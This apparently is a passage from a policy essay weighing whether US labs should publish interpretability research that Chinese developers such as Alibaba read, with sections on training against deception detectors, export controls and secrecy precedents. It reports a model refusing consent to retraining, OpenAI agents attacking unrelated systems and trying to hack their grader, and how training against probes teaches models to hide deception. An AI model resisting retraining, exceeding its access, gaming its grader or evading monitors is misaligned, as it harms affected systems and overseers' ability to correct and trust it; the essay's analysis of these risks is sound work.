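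Critics also worry about what the interpretability team chooses to study. In the 2023 discussion, one commenter guessed that the team was under a lot of pressure to produce insights that would help the rest of Anthropic build more capable models. The commenter had found it more reliable to judge an organisation's incentives as a whole than to assume one team had quite different goals.

Someone else replied that they doubted managers were setting research targets that depended on gains in capabilities. They thought the team probably chose its directions almost freely, and that the company influenced it through hiring and culture. The critic then described a milder pressure, saying that people want to impress their colleagues and that the most exciting work at Anthropic tends to be connected to making models more useful. The critic didn't think this was the main influence on the team, but expected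 it to be substantial. A third person thought the team sincerely wanted to understand networks without making them smarter, but that the company surely funded the work partly for a possible competitive edge.

None of them offered evidence from inside the team. The milder claim is plausible because it would be true of almost any workplace, but that also means it reveals little about Anthropic. The team's shift in late 2026 towards work useful within months could come from that pressure or from a belief that dangerous AI is close.

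A policy can be right even if the company benefits from it. Outsiders found that the open NLAs mostly summarise, and that would be just as true if Anthropic had released them only to attract recruits. But motives matter for predicting what the company will do next. Nobody needs to know whether it puts safety or business first while publishing serves both, but if a safety method becomes valuable enough to sell, that priority will determine whether anyone else can use it.

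The most informative evidence would come from cases where Anthropic's safety and business motives conflict. If safety matters more to the company, it should sometimes give away a commercially valuable detector or publish a finding that delays one of its own products. If business matters more, it should publish less as its methods get closer to market, and the papers it withholds should more often be profitable than dangerous. An outside body could check this if it saw every decision to withhold a paper and the reason recorded at the time.

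The evidence is mixed. Anthropic has published some unflattering material about its models. The system card includes a case where Mythos 5 calmly refused to consent to retraining and promised not to sabotage anything, while the tool described it as "weighing sabotage". Anthropic warns that the tool may have picked this up from the subject of the conversation. A company that only wanted good publicity might have left the example out, although a reputation for candour also benefits a company that markets itself on safety.

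### When the detector becomes a target

A published detection method can also do harm by giving developers something to train against. Amodei recommends treating interpretability like a hidden test set, the examples that machine-learning researchers keep out of training to check whether a model has learned the task or only memorised the answers. If developers train a model until its internals look honest, they can no longer use those internals to check whether it is honest.

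Suppose 20 out of 100 candidate models are deceptive, and a detector catches 18 of them without accusing any honest ones. If the developer discards those 18, two of the remaining 82 are deceptive, or about 2%. Suppose instead that the developer trains the 18 until the detector stops flagging them, and that half become honest while the other half learn to hide their deception. All 100 models now pass, but 11 are deceptive. The numbers are invented, but they show how a detector can look more successful while the danger grows.

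Amodei advises developers to be very hesitant to train production models directly on interpretability results. He also advises against consulting those results too often when deciding how to change the training, because each decision passes on a little information about the test. A pass-or-fail result conveys at most one bit, so 20 such decisions leak at most 20 bits, whereas training on a score for every transcript could leak far more. Amodei compares using interpretability to a doctor scanning a patient, prescribing a drug and scanning again to see whether it is working. The comparison is limited because a model in training, unlike a tumour, might learn what the test detects.

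Anthropic follows the first part of this advice, since it says it never used probe scores as a direct training signal for Mythos 5. Its record on the second part is less clear. The company ran probes during most of the later training and fixed some of the problems they revealed, which is the slow leak that Amodei described. Fixing a known problem is usually better than leaving it in the model, but Anthropic doesn't report how many times it did so in its account of the monitoring. Without that number, readers can't tell how independent the probes still were when the company used them to assess the finished model.

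Publishing extends the risk to other companies' models. Outsiders can't train Claude against Anthropic's probes, but any developer can build an NLA from the released code and train its own model until the explanations look harmless. The developer might do this in good faith, but an auditor who later used the same method on that model would learn very little.

The auditor could instead use a published method but keep its probes and test cases private. Outsiders could still find general faults in the method, as they did with the open NLAs. This would protect the audit only partly, because a model trained to evade one dishonesty probe may also evade similar ones. The auditor would also need access to the model's internals, which labs rarely give outsiders.

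## How rival national programmes use published interpretability research

Alibaba is one of the developers that have adopted the US labs' published methods, and it has already used them to change how it trains models. The US labs consider China's national programme to include companies and universities whose work the state can draw on, such as Alibaba, as well as what the state runs or funds. That doesn't mean the government asked these companies and universities to do interpretability research.

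### From Fudan to Alibaba

In October 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), which describes sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The team cited a Google DeepMind paper from that July on a new type of autoencoder, an August update from Anthropic's interpretability team, and a list of project ideas from Apollo Research. A Chinese university team was therefore citing the DeepMind and Anthropic work within two or three months of its publication. A six-month embargo, like the one DeepMind later adopted for some papers, would have lasted longer than that, though the citations don't show how much the Fudan team needed the work.

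Alibaba's Qwen team released a larger collection for its own models in May 2026. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes autoencoders for every layer of seven models, the largest with 35 billion weights. The paper's figures add up to 544 autoencoders with more than 36 million features in total. That is roughly the scale of Google DeepMind's main release for Gemma 2, almost two years earlier. But Alibaba's tools read only the residual stream, the running total of activations that each layer adds to, while Google DeepMind's also cover the separate parts of a layer.

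Alibaba's team trained its autoencoders largely with public Western methods. The autoencoders keep only the 50 or 100 most active features, the approach OpenAI described in 2024, and the team took its remedy for dead features from the same paper. To keep training stable, the team discarded extreme activations, following the open code of Samuel Marks and colleagues.

Other researchers have since filled some of the gaps in Alibaba's release. Alibaba used private data to train its Qwen3 autoencoders and made them for the base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a set for the assistant versions, trained on public text so that others can reproduce it. This set covers more positions inside each layer but includes only models with up to 8 billion weights.

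The Shanghai AI Laboratory's link to the state is easier to see because the laboratory is state-backed. Its head, Zhou Bowen, is among the Chinese scientists who have spoken most about AI safety, according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. The state presumably has easy access to the laboratory's expertise, but that doesn't show that the laboratory has given it any interpretability methods.

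An October 2026 briefing listed in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covers how DeepSeek, probably the best-known Chinese developer abroad, reduces reward hacking. Reward hacking is when a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. Developers can work on this problem without looking inside the model, so this work is weak evidence that DeepSeek does interpretability research.

Chinese AI safety research has grown quickly. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on the risks of advanced AI over the six months to May 2024, and identified 11 key research groups. *Nathan Goes to China*, The Cognitive Revolution's account of a 2026 visit, put the rate at 50 to 60 a month by the middle of that year. These figures cover all safety research, including tests of dangerous abilities, so they don't show how fast interpretability has grown.

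The same account describes a large Chinese technology company that runs an AI agent to read American discussion of AI safety every day and report on it. An author's choice among Hobbhahn and Chan's public venues makes almost no difference to whether such a company sees the research, and the only option that keeps it from them is sharing it only within Hobbhahn and Chan's private circle.

### What Alibaba does with the features

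Deng and colleagues complain that researchers mostly use autoencoders to describe a model after the fact. They want autoencoders to become a practical way of "controlling, auditing, and improving" models, and their experiments do some of each.

The team also worked on models that suddenly switch language. Boyi Deng and others had published a 2025 paper on features that respond to particular languages. The team then found that the Chinese feature becomes gradually more active in the words just before a model switches to Chinese. Subtracting that feature's direction from the activations made the switch less likely, while subtracting another language's feature had almost no effect.

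They turned this into a training method by adding a penalty to the usual measure of prediction error:

*L* = *L*(prediction) + λ · mean of max(0, *f* − α)

Here *f* is the strength of the Chinese feature on text in another language, α is its normal strength in that language, and λ scales the penalty. The penalty applies only when *f* exceeds α. After training with this interpretability-based penalty on 210,000 examples, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights slipped into Chinese in 0.22% of its answers, compared with 0.81% after ordinary fine-tuning. The 8-billion-weight model improved less, from 0.96% to 0.66%, which was hardly better than the 0.70% achieved with a rival penalty method.

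Anthropic had a similar problem when early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian. Its researchers used their tool to find the faulty training data. Alibaba's team instead trained directly against the feature, which Amodei advises developers to be very hesitant to do. The risk is small when the feature stands for a language, because anyone can see which language a model is writing in. But Deng and colleagues also suggest using features to monitor for deception and, separately, using them in training. A developer that did both with the same feature could lose the ability to detect deception with it.

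Alibaba's work on endless repetition is a better example of interpretability making a model more capable. In reinforcement learning, a model produces a group of answers to each question and learns to favour the better ones. It rarely loops during training, so it gets little practice at avoiding loops. The team found features that become stronger as a model repeats itself, and amplified them in one answer per group to cause a loop deliberately. The model then learned from this bad example. The team didn't just suppress the features because these were also active when a user had asked the model to repeat something.

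Loops became much rarer at all three model sizes, and scores rose on a test of school mathematics in several languages. The largest model's score rose from 76.6% to 82.4% with this training, compared with 77.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The smallest model scored 5.9 points higher than it did with ordinary training, and the middle one 1.4 points higher. But the two larger models were slightly worse at following instructions than they were after ordinary training, and Deng and colleagues say the method does not improve general capability in every area. They had first tried to improve the model's answers by amplifying features, but this didn't make it more accurate on problems with several steps.

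This bears more directly on the capabilities debate than H3 or Mamba does, because the developer used the features themselves in training. The benefits are modest, though, and the experiments used models with at most 30 billion parameters.

### When better safety data makes a model more helpful

An Anthropic finding about Claude also shaped Alibaba's work on safety training. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers argued that a model already has a concept of harmful content before it learns to refuse harmful requests, and that later training links this concept to refusal. Deng and colleagues reasoned that a model might have many harmful concepts that training had not yet linked to refusal. They looked for safety-related features that the existing training examples never activated, had an AI write examples to fit those features, and kept only the examples that activated them.

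The existing examples came from WildJailbreak, a public dataset, and OpenAI's models wrote most of the new ones. The results for an 8-billion-weight Qwen model were:

| Safety examples in training | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 existing | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 new without target features | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
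| 4,000 existing, 4,000 new for target features | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 existing | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

In an experiment, an Anthropic publication about safety helped Alibaba make a more useful product. The targeted examples did nearly as well as 15 times as much ordinary safety data, but the whole gain came from refusing fewer harmless requests. Harmful requests succeeded slightly more often than with either of the other sets of 8,000 examples. The overall score weights both kinds of mistake equally, so a model can score as safer while becoming slightly easier to misuse.

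This case also gives some reason to doubt that findings about one company's model are fairly safe to publish. Alibaba couldn't inspect Claude, but it didn't need to, because the finding suggested something general about how models learn to refuse.

### Control of content

Alibaba also used features to detect toxic text in 13 languages. The method compares toxic and harmless examples, picks the features that differ most, and flags any text that activates them. With a tenth of the original examples, the classifier kept about 99% of its performance.

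The method doesn't depend on the text being toxic. Someone with examples of politically sensitive writing could find the corresponding features in the same way, then use them to flag such writing or suppress them as the model generates text. Deng and colleagues don't report doing this, so it is an inference about what the tools permit. They forbid users of the tools to spread harmful content that violates "socialist core values", and their examples are pornographic, violent, discriminatory or inflammatory content.

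Chinese regulators have an obvious interest in that use. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after China's main AI conference, found that the authorities still cared mainly about information security and whether AI-generated content followed state rules. It also found that leading Chinese developers generally treated safety as a legal obligation rather than a research priority of their own. Several people at the conference blamed US chip restrictions for leaving developers with less computing power for testing.

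Researchers debating publication have worried that it could speed up capabilities or make detectors easier to evade, but have said little about governments using interpretability to tighten control over what a model tells their citizens. Such a government would be using interpretability successfully, for a purpose that many of the researchers would probably dislike, without making the model more powerful or hiding its faults.

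### Testing before release

Anthropic has described how it ran interpretability tools on Claude before release. Alibaba's published experiments instead compare training methods, starting from Qwen models that were already public or from research versions of them. Alibaba may also inspect new models privately, as Anthropic did with its natural language autoencoders before publishing them, but *Qwen-Scope* is not evidence that such inspections are part of Alibaba's release procedure.

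Chinese developers face outside safety tests. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated institute, invited companies to register for its 2026 assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A company that sees safety mainly as compliance will probably do what its assessors check. If the assessors look only at a model's answers, the company has little reason to pay for an examination of the model's internals.

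China's main technical guidance gives some support to interpretability. In its 2024 AI Safety Governance Framework, the national standards committee TC260 named poor explainability as a risk of AI models and told developers to keep making models more explainable. The second version, from September 2025, kept the structure of the first and added a way to grade risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. TC260 has since issued a third. But explainability is broader than reverse-engineering a network. A developer could claim progress on it by having a model give reasons for its answers, even if those reasons don't match what the model computed.

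The government's interests may be widening. In February 2025 Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as the country's self-declared counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* lists Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation among its founding members. By September 2026 China's AI regulator had also flagged the risk of losing control of AI, according to another Concordia AI briefing. That concern gives a regulator a reason to examine what happens inside a model, whereas content can usually be policed by reading the output.

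### Military use

The US government has given a military reason for funding interpretability. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 says developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. According to a passage of the plan quoted by Breaking Defense, this unpredictability makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The plan calls for a research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and for the next national research strategy to include interpretability. IAPS, a think tank, welcomed both proposals but wanted the work to extend to neglected problems such as how several AI systems interact.

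The plan's recommendation shows that a defence ministry can want interpretability for the same basic reason as a safety researcher, which is to know when a model will fail. The recommendation doesn't provide funding or settle whether DARPA will make its results public.

The Chinese military presumably has the same need. It could download a Qwen model and Alibaba's autoencoders, adapt both, and run them on machines with no outside connection, without outsiders knowing. This is an inference from what is available, since the papers from Fudan and Alibaba don't show whether it has done so. Any benefit to the military so far is probably small. Simple linear probes beat autoencoders in Google DeepMind's tests, so an army that wanted reliable warnings might not start with Alibaba's tools.

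### What comes back

Much recent American interpretability work also depends on Chinese releases. Cammarata used a Qwen model to estimate how many neurons have one main job, and Bazzani and Mossing used another to improve Anthropic's natural language autoencoders. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes a wide range of Chinese open-weight models, which have many users around the world. Researchers who want to examine a strong model without joining the company that made it often choose one of these.

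Fudan's collection has also become part of the shared literature, and later papers such as *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) and *MoRFI* (2026) cite it.

Oddly, Alibaba's engineers can use Anthropic's finished lenses for Qwen3.6-27B, while outsiders can't study Claude's internals. Because Alibaba releases its models' weights, it gets free tools and free inspection of those models, and American researchers get models whose internals they can study. If the US labs stopped publishing, outside researchers could still study Qwen, but Alibaba would lose a steady supply of methods for improving it.

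### What a rival may lawfully read

Under US export rules, a Chinese engineer can read all the published work described here without anyone needing a licence. Under *§ 734.7 Published* (eCFR, as of August 2026), unclassified technology or software falls outside the rules once its owner has made it available to the public with no limit on passing it on. Posting it on an open website or presenting it at a conference that the interested public can attend is enough. The exceptions cover some encryption software and files for making guns, not interpretability research.

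The exemption also covers a draft manuscript sent to a foreign co-author or a journal editor, provided the researcher intends to make it public if the journal accepts it. A neighbouring section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) protects fundamental research whose results the researchers intend to publish.

US export controls exclude published information and fundamental research, but neither exclusion covers research that a lab intends to keep private. Whether the lab needs a licence to share that research depends on the technology, its destination and its recipient. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export.

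This is a problem for the trusted circles that Soares, Hobbhahn and Chan proposed, whose members would probably come from several countries. Members would have to promise not to pass results on, so those results would not count as published. If the government decided to control such results, a careful American lab might need permission to show one to a trusted colleague in London, even though a less careful lab could post it online, where people in Beijing could read it.

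On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by shutting off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. A week later, Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) explained that the order was new because it applied technology-transfer laws to the mere use of a model. The department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*.

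The order covered only models, so a researcher at Alibaba could still read Anthropic's published interpretability research on earlier versions of Claude during the weeks when a customer in Paris couldn't use Fable 5.

China has proposed a similar exemption for published work. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, and allowed public comment until 15 November. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would not cover technology already public through academic papers or open-source releases.

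The draft may restrict new releases more than the American rule does. It would simplify licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that a Chinese company might need a licence the first time it releases a restricted technology. An American lab can put an unclassified interpretability method beyond export control just by posting it.

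## Whether the reasons for publishing hold when rival states are readers

US labs can legally publish interpretability research that Chinese engineers can read, but that doesn't settle whether the labs should publish it. In 2025 Amodei urged the whole scientific community to work on interpretability, which requires labs to publish at least some of their methods. That is hard to combine with his other aim, which was for the United States and other democracies to stay ahead of China in AI, partly to give interpretability time to mature.

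### A lead to spend

Amodei thought well-enforced export controls on chips could give democracies a lead of one or two years. They could use part of that lead to hold back the most powerful systems until interpretability was more reliable, and still finish ahead. He argued that even a year matters in such a young field, since a year before he wrote, researchers couldn't trace a model's steps or identify millions of concepts inside it. He expected that without export controls, the United States and China would reach powerful AI at the same time, and that their rivalry would make any slowdown essentially impossible.

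Amodei wants to build up a lead over rival states, but he also encourages publishing, which may shorten it. He described his proposals as good ideas in their own right with few meaningful downsides, and didn't discuss whether one might undermine another. Compared with keeping a result private, publishing it shortens the lead by however much time it saves a rival. Outsiders may improve the method in return, but the rival can also use any improvements they publish.

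Amodei might answer that the lead depends on hardware. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that he asked Washington in September 2026 not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. Anthropic had taken a similar position in a policy paper that May. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports that the company called computing power the critical bottleneck and cited an estimate that Huawei would have only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026. Chinese labs stay close anyway, and Anthropic blamed this on their access to American chips and on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers), neither of which involves reading American papers.

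Anthropic is not a neutral judge of this account, which lets it publish with a clear conscience. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company's beliefs about China to religious dogma, held with more confidence than the facts support. But the emphasis on hardware has some independent support. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, but a research lead of only a few months. If a published idea halves the computing needed for some task, both countries can do twice as much of it, and the United States can still do about nine times as much as China.

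How long the leader can safely wait depends on when the rival will reach a given level of ability, not on the ratio. A more efficient method brings that date forward even if the rival has few chips.

Amodei's later essays make the date more important. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes deliberately slowing the improvement of AI models. He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. But according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he also thinks democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. On that view, if publishing shortens the lead, it shortens the time available for safety work by the same amount.

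In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) wrote that safety innovations, "once published, could be adopted by other companies". He also wrote that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, and supported working with China on safety while keeping export controls. Sharing safety research while withholding hardware is a coherent policy as long as the research does little for capabilities. Interpretability has met that condition fairly well so far, because its measured benefits to capabilities are small. But if Parrack is right about the research lead, the United States leads by a few months rather than the one or two years Amodei hoped for, and even small losses of that lead matter more.

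### What the reasons assume about readers

The labs' main reasons for publishing are that it brings in more researchers, exposes mistakes, spreads good practice and helps safety more than capabilities. Each depends on an assumption about what readers will do.

Publishing to attract more researchers works only if some readers take up interpretability and share what they find. Chinese universities and companies partly meet this condition, since teams at Fudan and Alibaba have released tools of their own. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for Americans, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

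American AI has benefited before from published research done in China. In 2015 Kaiming He's team at Microsoft Research Asia, the company's research centre in China, introduced deep residual networks. The residual stream that interpretability researchers study in language models comes from that design.

A military laboratory would probably read everything and publish nothing. That would reduce the publishing lab's lead, but it wouldn't stop students in Boston or Edinburgh from joining the field. The argument that publishing attracts researchers therefore still holds when a rival state is reading, provided that enough other readers contribute.

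The same is true of scrutiny, up to a point. After an outsider found that Anthropic's open natural language autoencoders mostly summarise, everyone who used them could take that into account. An engineer in a rival programme who found a similar flaw might keep quiet about it, especially if it could help them get past an American company's monitoring. Publishing still helps if readers who report flaws find most of them soon enough, as happened in that case. It could do harm if a state puts far more effort into finding a method's flaws than academics do, which is plausible once companies rely on the method to guard valuable systems.

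Letting outside scientists check a lab's findings matters more when those scientists work in rival states. Anthropic hopes to warn the world if it finds strong evidence that advanced AI is dangerous, and a slowdown that includes China would require Chinese officials to believe the warning. They are unlikely to take an American company's word for it. China's commerce ministry responded with hostility when Amodei called for a slowdown in September. Secret evidence would be nearly useless for persuading Chinese officials, though it could still persuade officials in Washington. A published method would let Chinese scientists look for the same problem in Qwen, using their own computers, and report to their government.

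The hope of spreading good practice is much less secure. Amodei calls his strategy a "Race to the Top" and describes how it works among American companies. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

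Alibaba faces little of that pressure, since it presumably loses few recruits to Anthropic. Leading Chinese developers have tended to treat safety as a legal obligation, so they are more likely to adopt a practice if a regulator asks for it. Amodei suggested in 2025 that other countries could copy his proposed rule requiring companies to disclose their safety practices. Such a rule might work better in China than an appeal to competition. But a company can adopt a published method without the caution that came with it, as Alibaba did when it trained directly against interpretability features.

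Differential progress raises the most difficult problem. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that a key goal was to "differentially accelerate" safety work. But a paper's effect depends on who reads it, and one that mostly helps safety in California could mostly help capabilities in Hangzhou. A safety team can use a feature that tracks repetition to study how a model fails, while a product team can use the same feature to make the model better at mathematics, as Alibaba did.

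The reasons for publishing partly hold when rival states are readers, because some results are hard to use for anything except safety. Google DeepMind's negative results on sparse autoencoders would save a Chinese safety team time but be of little use to a product team. A general insight into why some networks learn faster would help the product team more than the safety team, so a lab that expects hostile readers has more reason to withhold it.

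### A safer rival or a stronger one

So far, a rival's safety progress has counted as a benefit. The best argument for this is that a serious AI accident would not stay inside one country. In 2026 a group of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. American computers would be just as exposed if those agents escaped from a data centre in Shanghai.

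Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race between the superpowers creates three dangers: a rival could overtake the leader, the competition could start a war, and humanity could lose control of AI far more intelligent than people. The third would harm the winner as much as the loser. They therefore want the United States to put more effort into AI safety, alone and with other countries. They also think China doesn't yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American lab that helps Chinese developers keep control of their models also protects Americans.

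The opposing argument is that a government can do more with AI it controls. Amodei, quoted by Bauschard, expects Chinese projects to take alignment risks that American companies work to avoid. If those projects avoid an alignment failure, he warns, China could gain military dominance over democracies, for instance by using AI to fly its drones. Published safety research makes an alignment failure less likely but Chinese military dominance more likely. Someone who fears both has to decide which is worse before deciding whether to help.

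Better control can also lead to more accidents, because people usually use a machine more when it becomes more trustworthy. Suppose, for illustration, that a new method halves the chance that an autonomous weapon fails on any mission, and the army therefore sends it on three times as many missions. The expected number of failures rises by 50%.

Interpretability has its own version of this problem because today's tools are only partly reliable. Rendall and colleagues worry that leaders in a crisit could rely too much on AI whose limits they don't understand. An accurate tool would show them those limits, but one that gave convincing, false explanations could make them trust the AI more when they should trust it less. The open natural language autoencoders do produce made-up quotations. This is a reason to publish a tool's failures prominently, where rivals can read them too.

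Fear of accidents seems the stronger consideration for methods that reveal hidden deception, because neither an army nor anyone else gains much from a weapon that secretly works against them. It is weaker for methods that give fine control over what a model does, because those may help a government use AI for surveillance or war without making a loss of control much less likely.

Even a pure safety benefit would not justify every release, because a lab can sometimes warn a rival about a problem without publishing the whole method. In November, Amodei applauded the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A warning that a certain kind of training produced deceptive agents could prevent an accident while revealing less than a paper with working code. But officials would have to trust the warning, and the engineers who needed it might never receive it.

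### What rivals could safely share

Bucknall and colleagues examined which safety research rivals could work on together. They assessed four areas of research for the risk that joint work might advance AI everywhere, help the rival more than its partner, expose secrets, or let one side sabotage the other, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

| Area | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
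| Verification | Checking how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors may learn about hardware or security |
| Protocols | Agreeing how to report an AI incident | Countries may bend standards to their own interests |
| Infrastructure | Sharing computers or research software | The other side can use them to build stronger AI |
| Evaluations | Testing a model for dangerous abilities | Good tests can reveal how to get more out of a model |

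They judged verification and protocols the easier areas for cooperation, but didn't think rivals should avoid the other two. Protocols mostly consist of what everyone already knows. Verification can be limited to confirming a particular claim, such as that a training run stayed below an agreed size. Evaluations are harder because researchers have to find out the most a model can do, and the methods they use can also make models more useful. For example, telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their performance on many tasks, and the same instruction is useful in ordinary products.

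Bucknall and colleagues cite a software package for studying the internals of open models as an example of infrastructure, but they don't list interpretability as one of their four areas. They say that software for safety research might also speed up work on capabilities, but perhaps only slightly, because developers already have so much software.

Their reasoning about verification suggests that interpretability would be harder to share than the easiest areas. They expect little risk when both sides only confirm something they already know, but more when a method uncovers properties of a system that its developers didn't know about, because a rival could use that knowledge to improve its own AI. Interpretability researchers look for such properties. How much a study would reveal also depends on the model, since a paper on Gemma reveals few commercial secrets, while a detailed one on Claude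 might reveal many.

Still, interpretability could eventually help verify agreements between rival states. Suppose the United States and China agreed not to deploy models that deceive their operators. Inspectors would need a way to check compliance that both governments trusted. Bucknall and colleagues argue that governments are more likely to trust a method they develop jointly, and that developing it openly, with rewards for finding flaws, would make a hidden backdoor easier to detect. A secret American deception detector would be of little use, however well it worked, because China would have no reason to accept its results.

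Partners in a joint research project can agree on what each will contribute and stop if one of them cheats, whereas a lab that publishes a paper gets no promise from its readers. Sharing privately within a trusted network would also let a lab set conditions, but leaving out Chinese researchers would give up much of the benefit to China's safety.

### The case for secrecy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for secrecy on national security grounds in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that the first country to build superintelligence could gain a decisive military advantage, and that the United States was likely to lose its lead unless labs protected their secrets from China. He wanted them to protect the ideas behind new algorithms as well as the models' weights, because a good idea can save a developer a great deal of computing power. He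 also argued that secrecy would help safety, because a country with a healthy lead can slow down at a dangerous moment, which it can't do if its rival has caught up.

Aschenbrenner's reasoning is much like Amodei's, but he calls for tighter control of ideas. He was mainly worried about theft of algorithmic breakthroughs, not about published papers on how a model represents cities. His argument applies to interpretability research only when it reveals how to build better models. By his reasoning, a lab should guard an insight that could cut training costs tenfold, even if a safety team found it.

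There is a precedent from 1940 for withholding a result from a rival state. Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University found that pure graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to be usable in a nuclear reactor. The physicist Leo Szilard pressed for the result to stay secret, and Fermi reluctantly agreed. In Germany, Walther Bothe's measurements, probably made with impure graphite, suggested that the material wouldn't work, and the German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Publishing the American result might have corrected the mistake, but it may not have changed the outcome, because some German scientists suspected impurities and the cost of removing them also counted against graphite.

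Secrecy has the best chance of working in cases like this one, where one measurement settled an important question, few people knew the answer, and the rival got it wrong. Most interpretability results are different, because an engineer who suspects that a method works can test it on an open model within days. But secrecy could work for a deep insight into network design, if only one team had it and nobody else thought to look for it.

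Ceasing to publish can also reveal information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. If Anthropic suddenly stopped publishing interpretability research, Chinese developers would have good reason to think it had found something useful. A lab that wants to hide one result would do better to keep publishing the others.

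Aschenbrenner's critics mostly object to the race itself. Rendall and colleagues point out that at most one country could win it, that this might not be the United States, and that trying to be first encourages everyone to neglect safety. They also cite analysts who think spies could make any advantage short-lived. For Aschenbrenner, the threat of spying is a reason to lock down the labs. Parrack agrees that an unreliable lead is worth little, and hopes a slower pace would give the labs time to improve their security. Until they do, withholding papers protects only the results that spies don't steal.

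Bauschard questions what counts as a lead, since one country could have the better model while the other has more robots and factories. A month's advantage on a test may therefore change very little in practice. He also argues that a very large American lead could be dangerous, and cites a warning from the research group FP Analytics that China might attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were about to reach AGI. If so, publishing may reduce the risk of war by giving up some of that lead.

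Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a different reason not to depend on the lead. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far more than the United States' lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, then try very hard to negotiate. Publishing safety research fits that plan well, because both governments would need to understand the danger. If China refused, he would have the United States develop AI as slowly as it could without losing. Publishing fits that fallback less well, because every month of lead would then matter.

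Secrecy may still be useful despite these replies, but its value depends on how long the lead is, whether it is secure, and what the leader would do with it.

### The precedent of nuclear locks

Bucknall and colleagues also describe how the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. These locks prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries clearly benefited from avoiding an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

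Publishing a method for detecting deception is similar in the first respect. Whether it is similar in the second depends on what the lab releases. Tools for an open model, such as Google DeepMind's collection for Gemma, reveal little about the lab's own systems, so they resemble the early locks. A study that explained why Claude reasons better than its competitors would be more like handing over part of the weapon's design.

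But interpretability can make a model better, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. The precedent therefore supports sharing safety technology with an enemy in principle, but it doesn't show that any particular interpretability paper should be shared.

### How much a month of lead is worth

An invented example shows what a lab would have to believe before publishing. Suppose that outsiders who read a paper return improvements worth 0.5 months of safety progress. There is a probability of 0.3 that the rival adopts the safety methods, and if it does, it gains 1 month of safety progress, which counts as much as a month gained at home. The paper also shortens the lead by 0.4 months. If a month of lead is worth *v* months of safety progress, publishing pays when:

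0.5 + (0.3 × 1) > 0.4 × *v*

So publishing does more good than harm unless a month of lead is worth more than 2 months of safety progress. If the rival never adopts the safety methods but still uses the research to improve capabilities, the threshold falls to 0.5 ÷ 0.4, or 1.25 months. Changing other assumptions moves the threshold much more.

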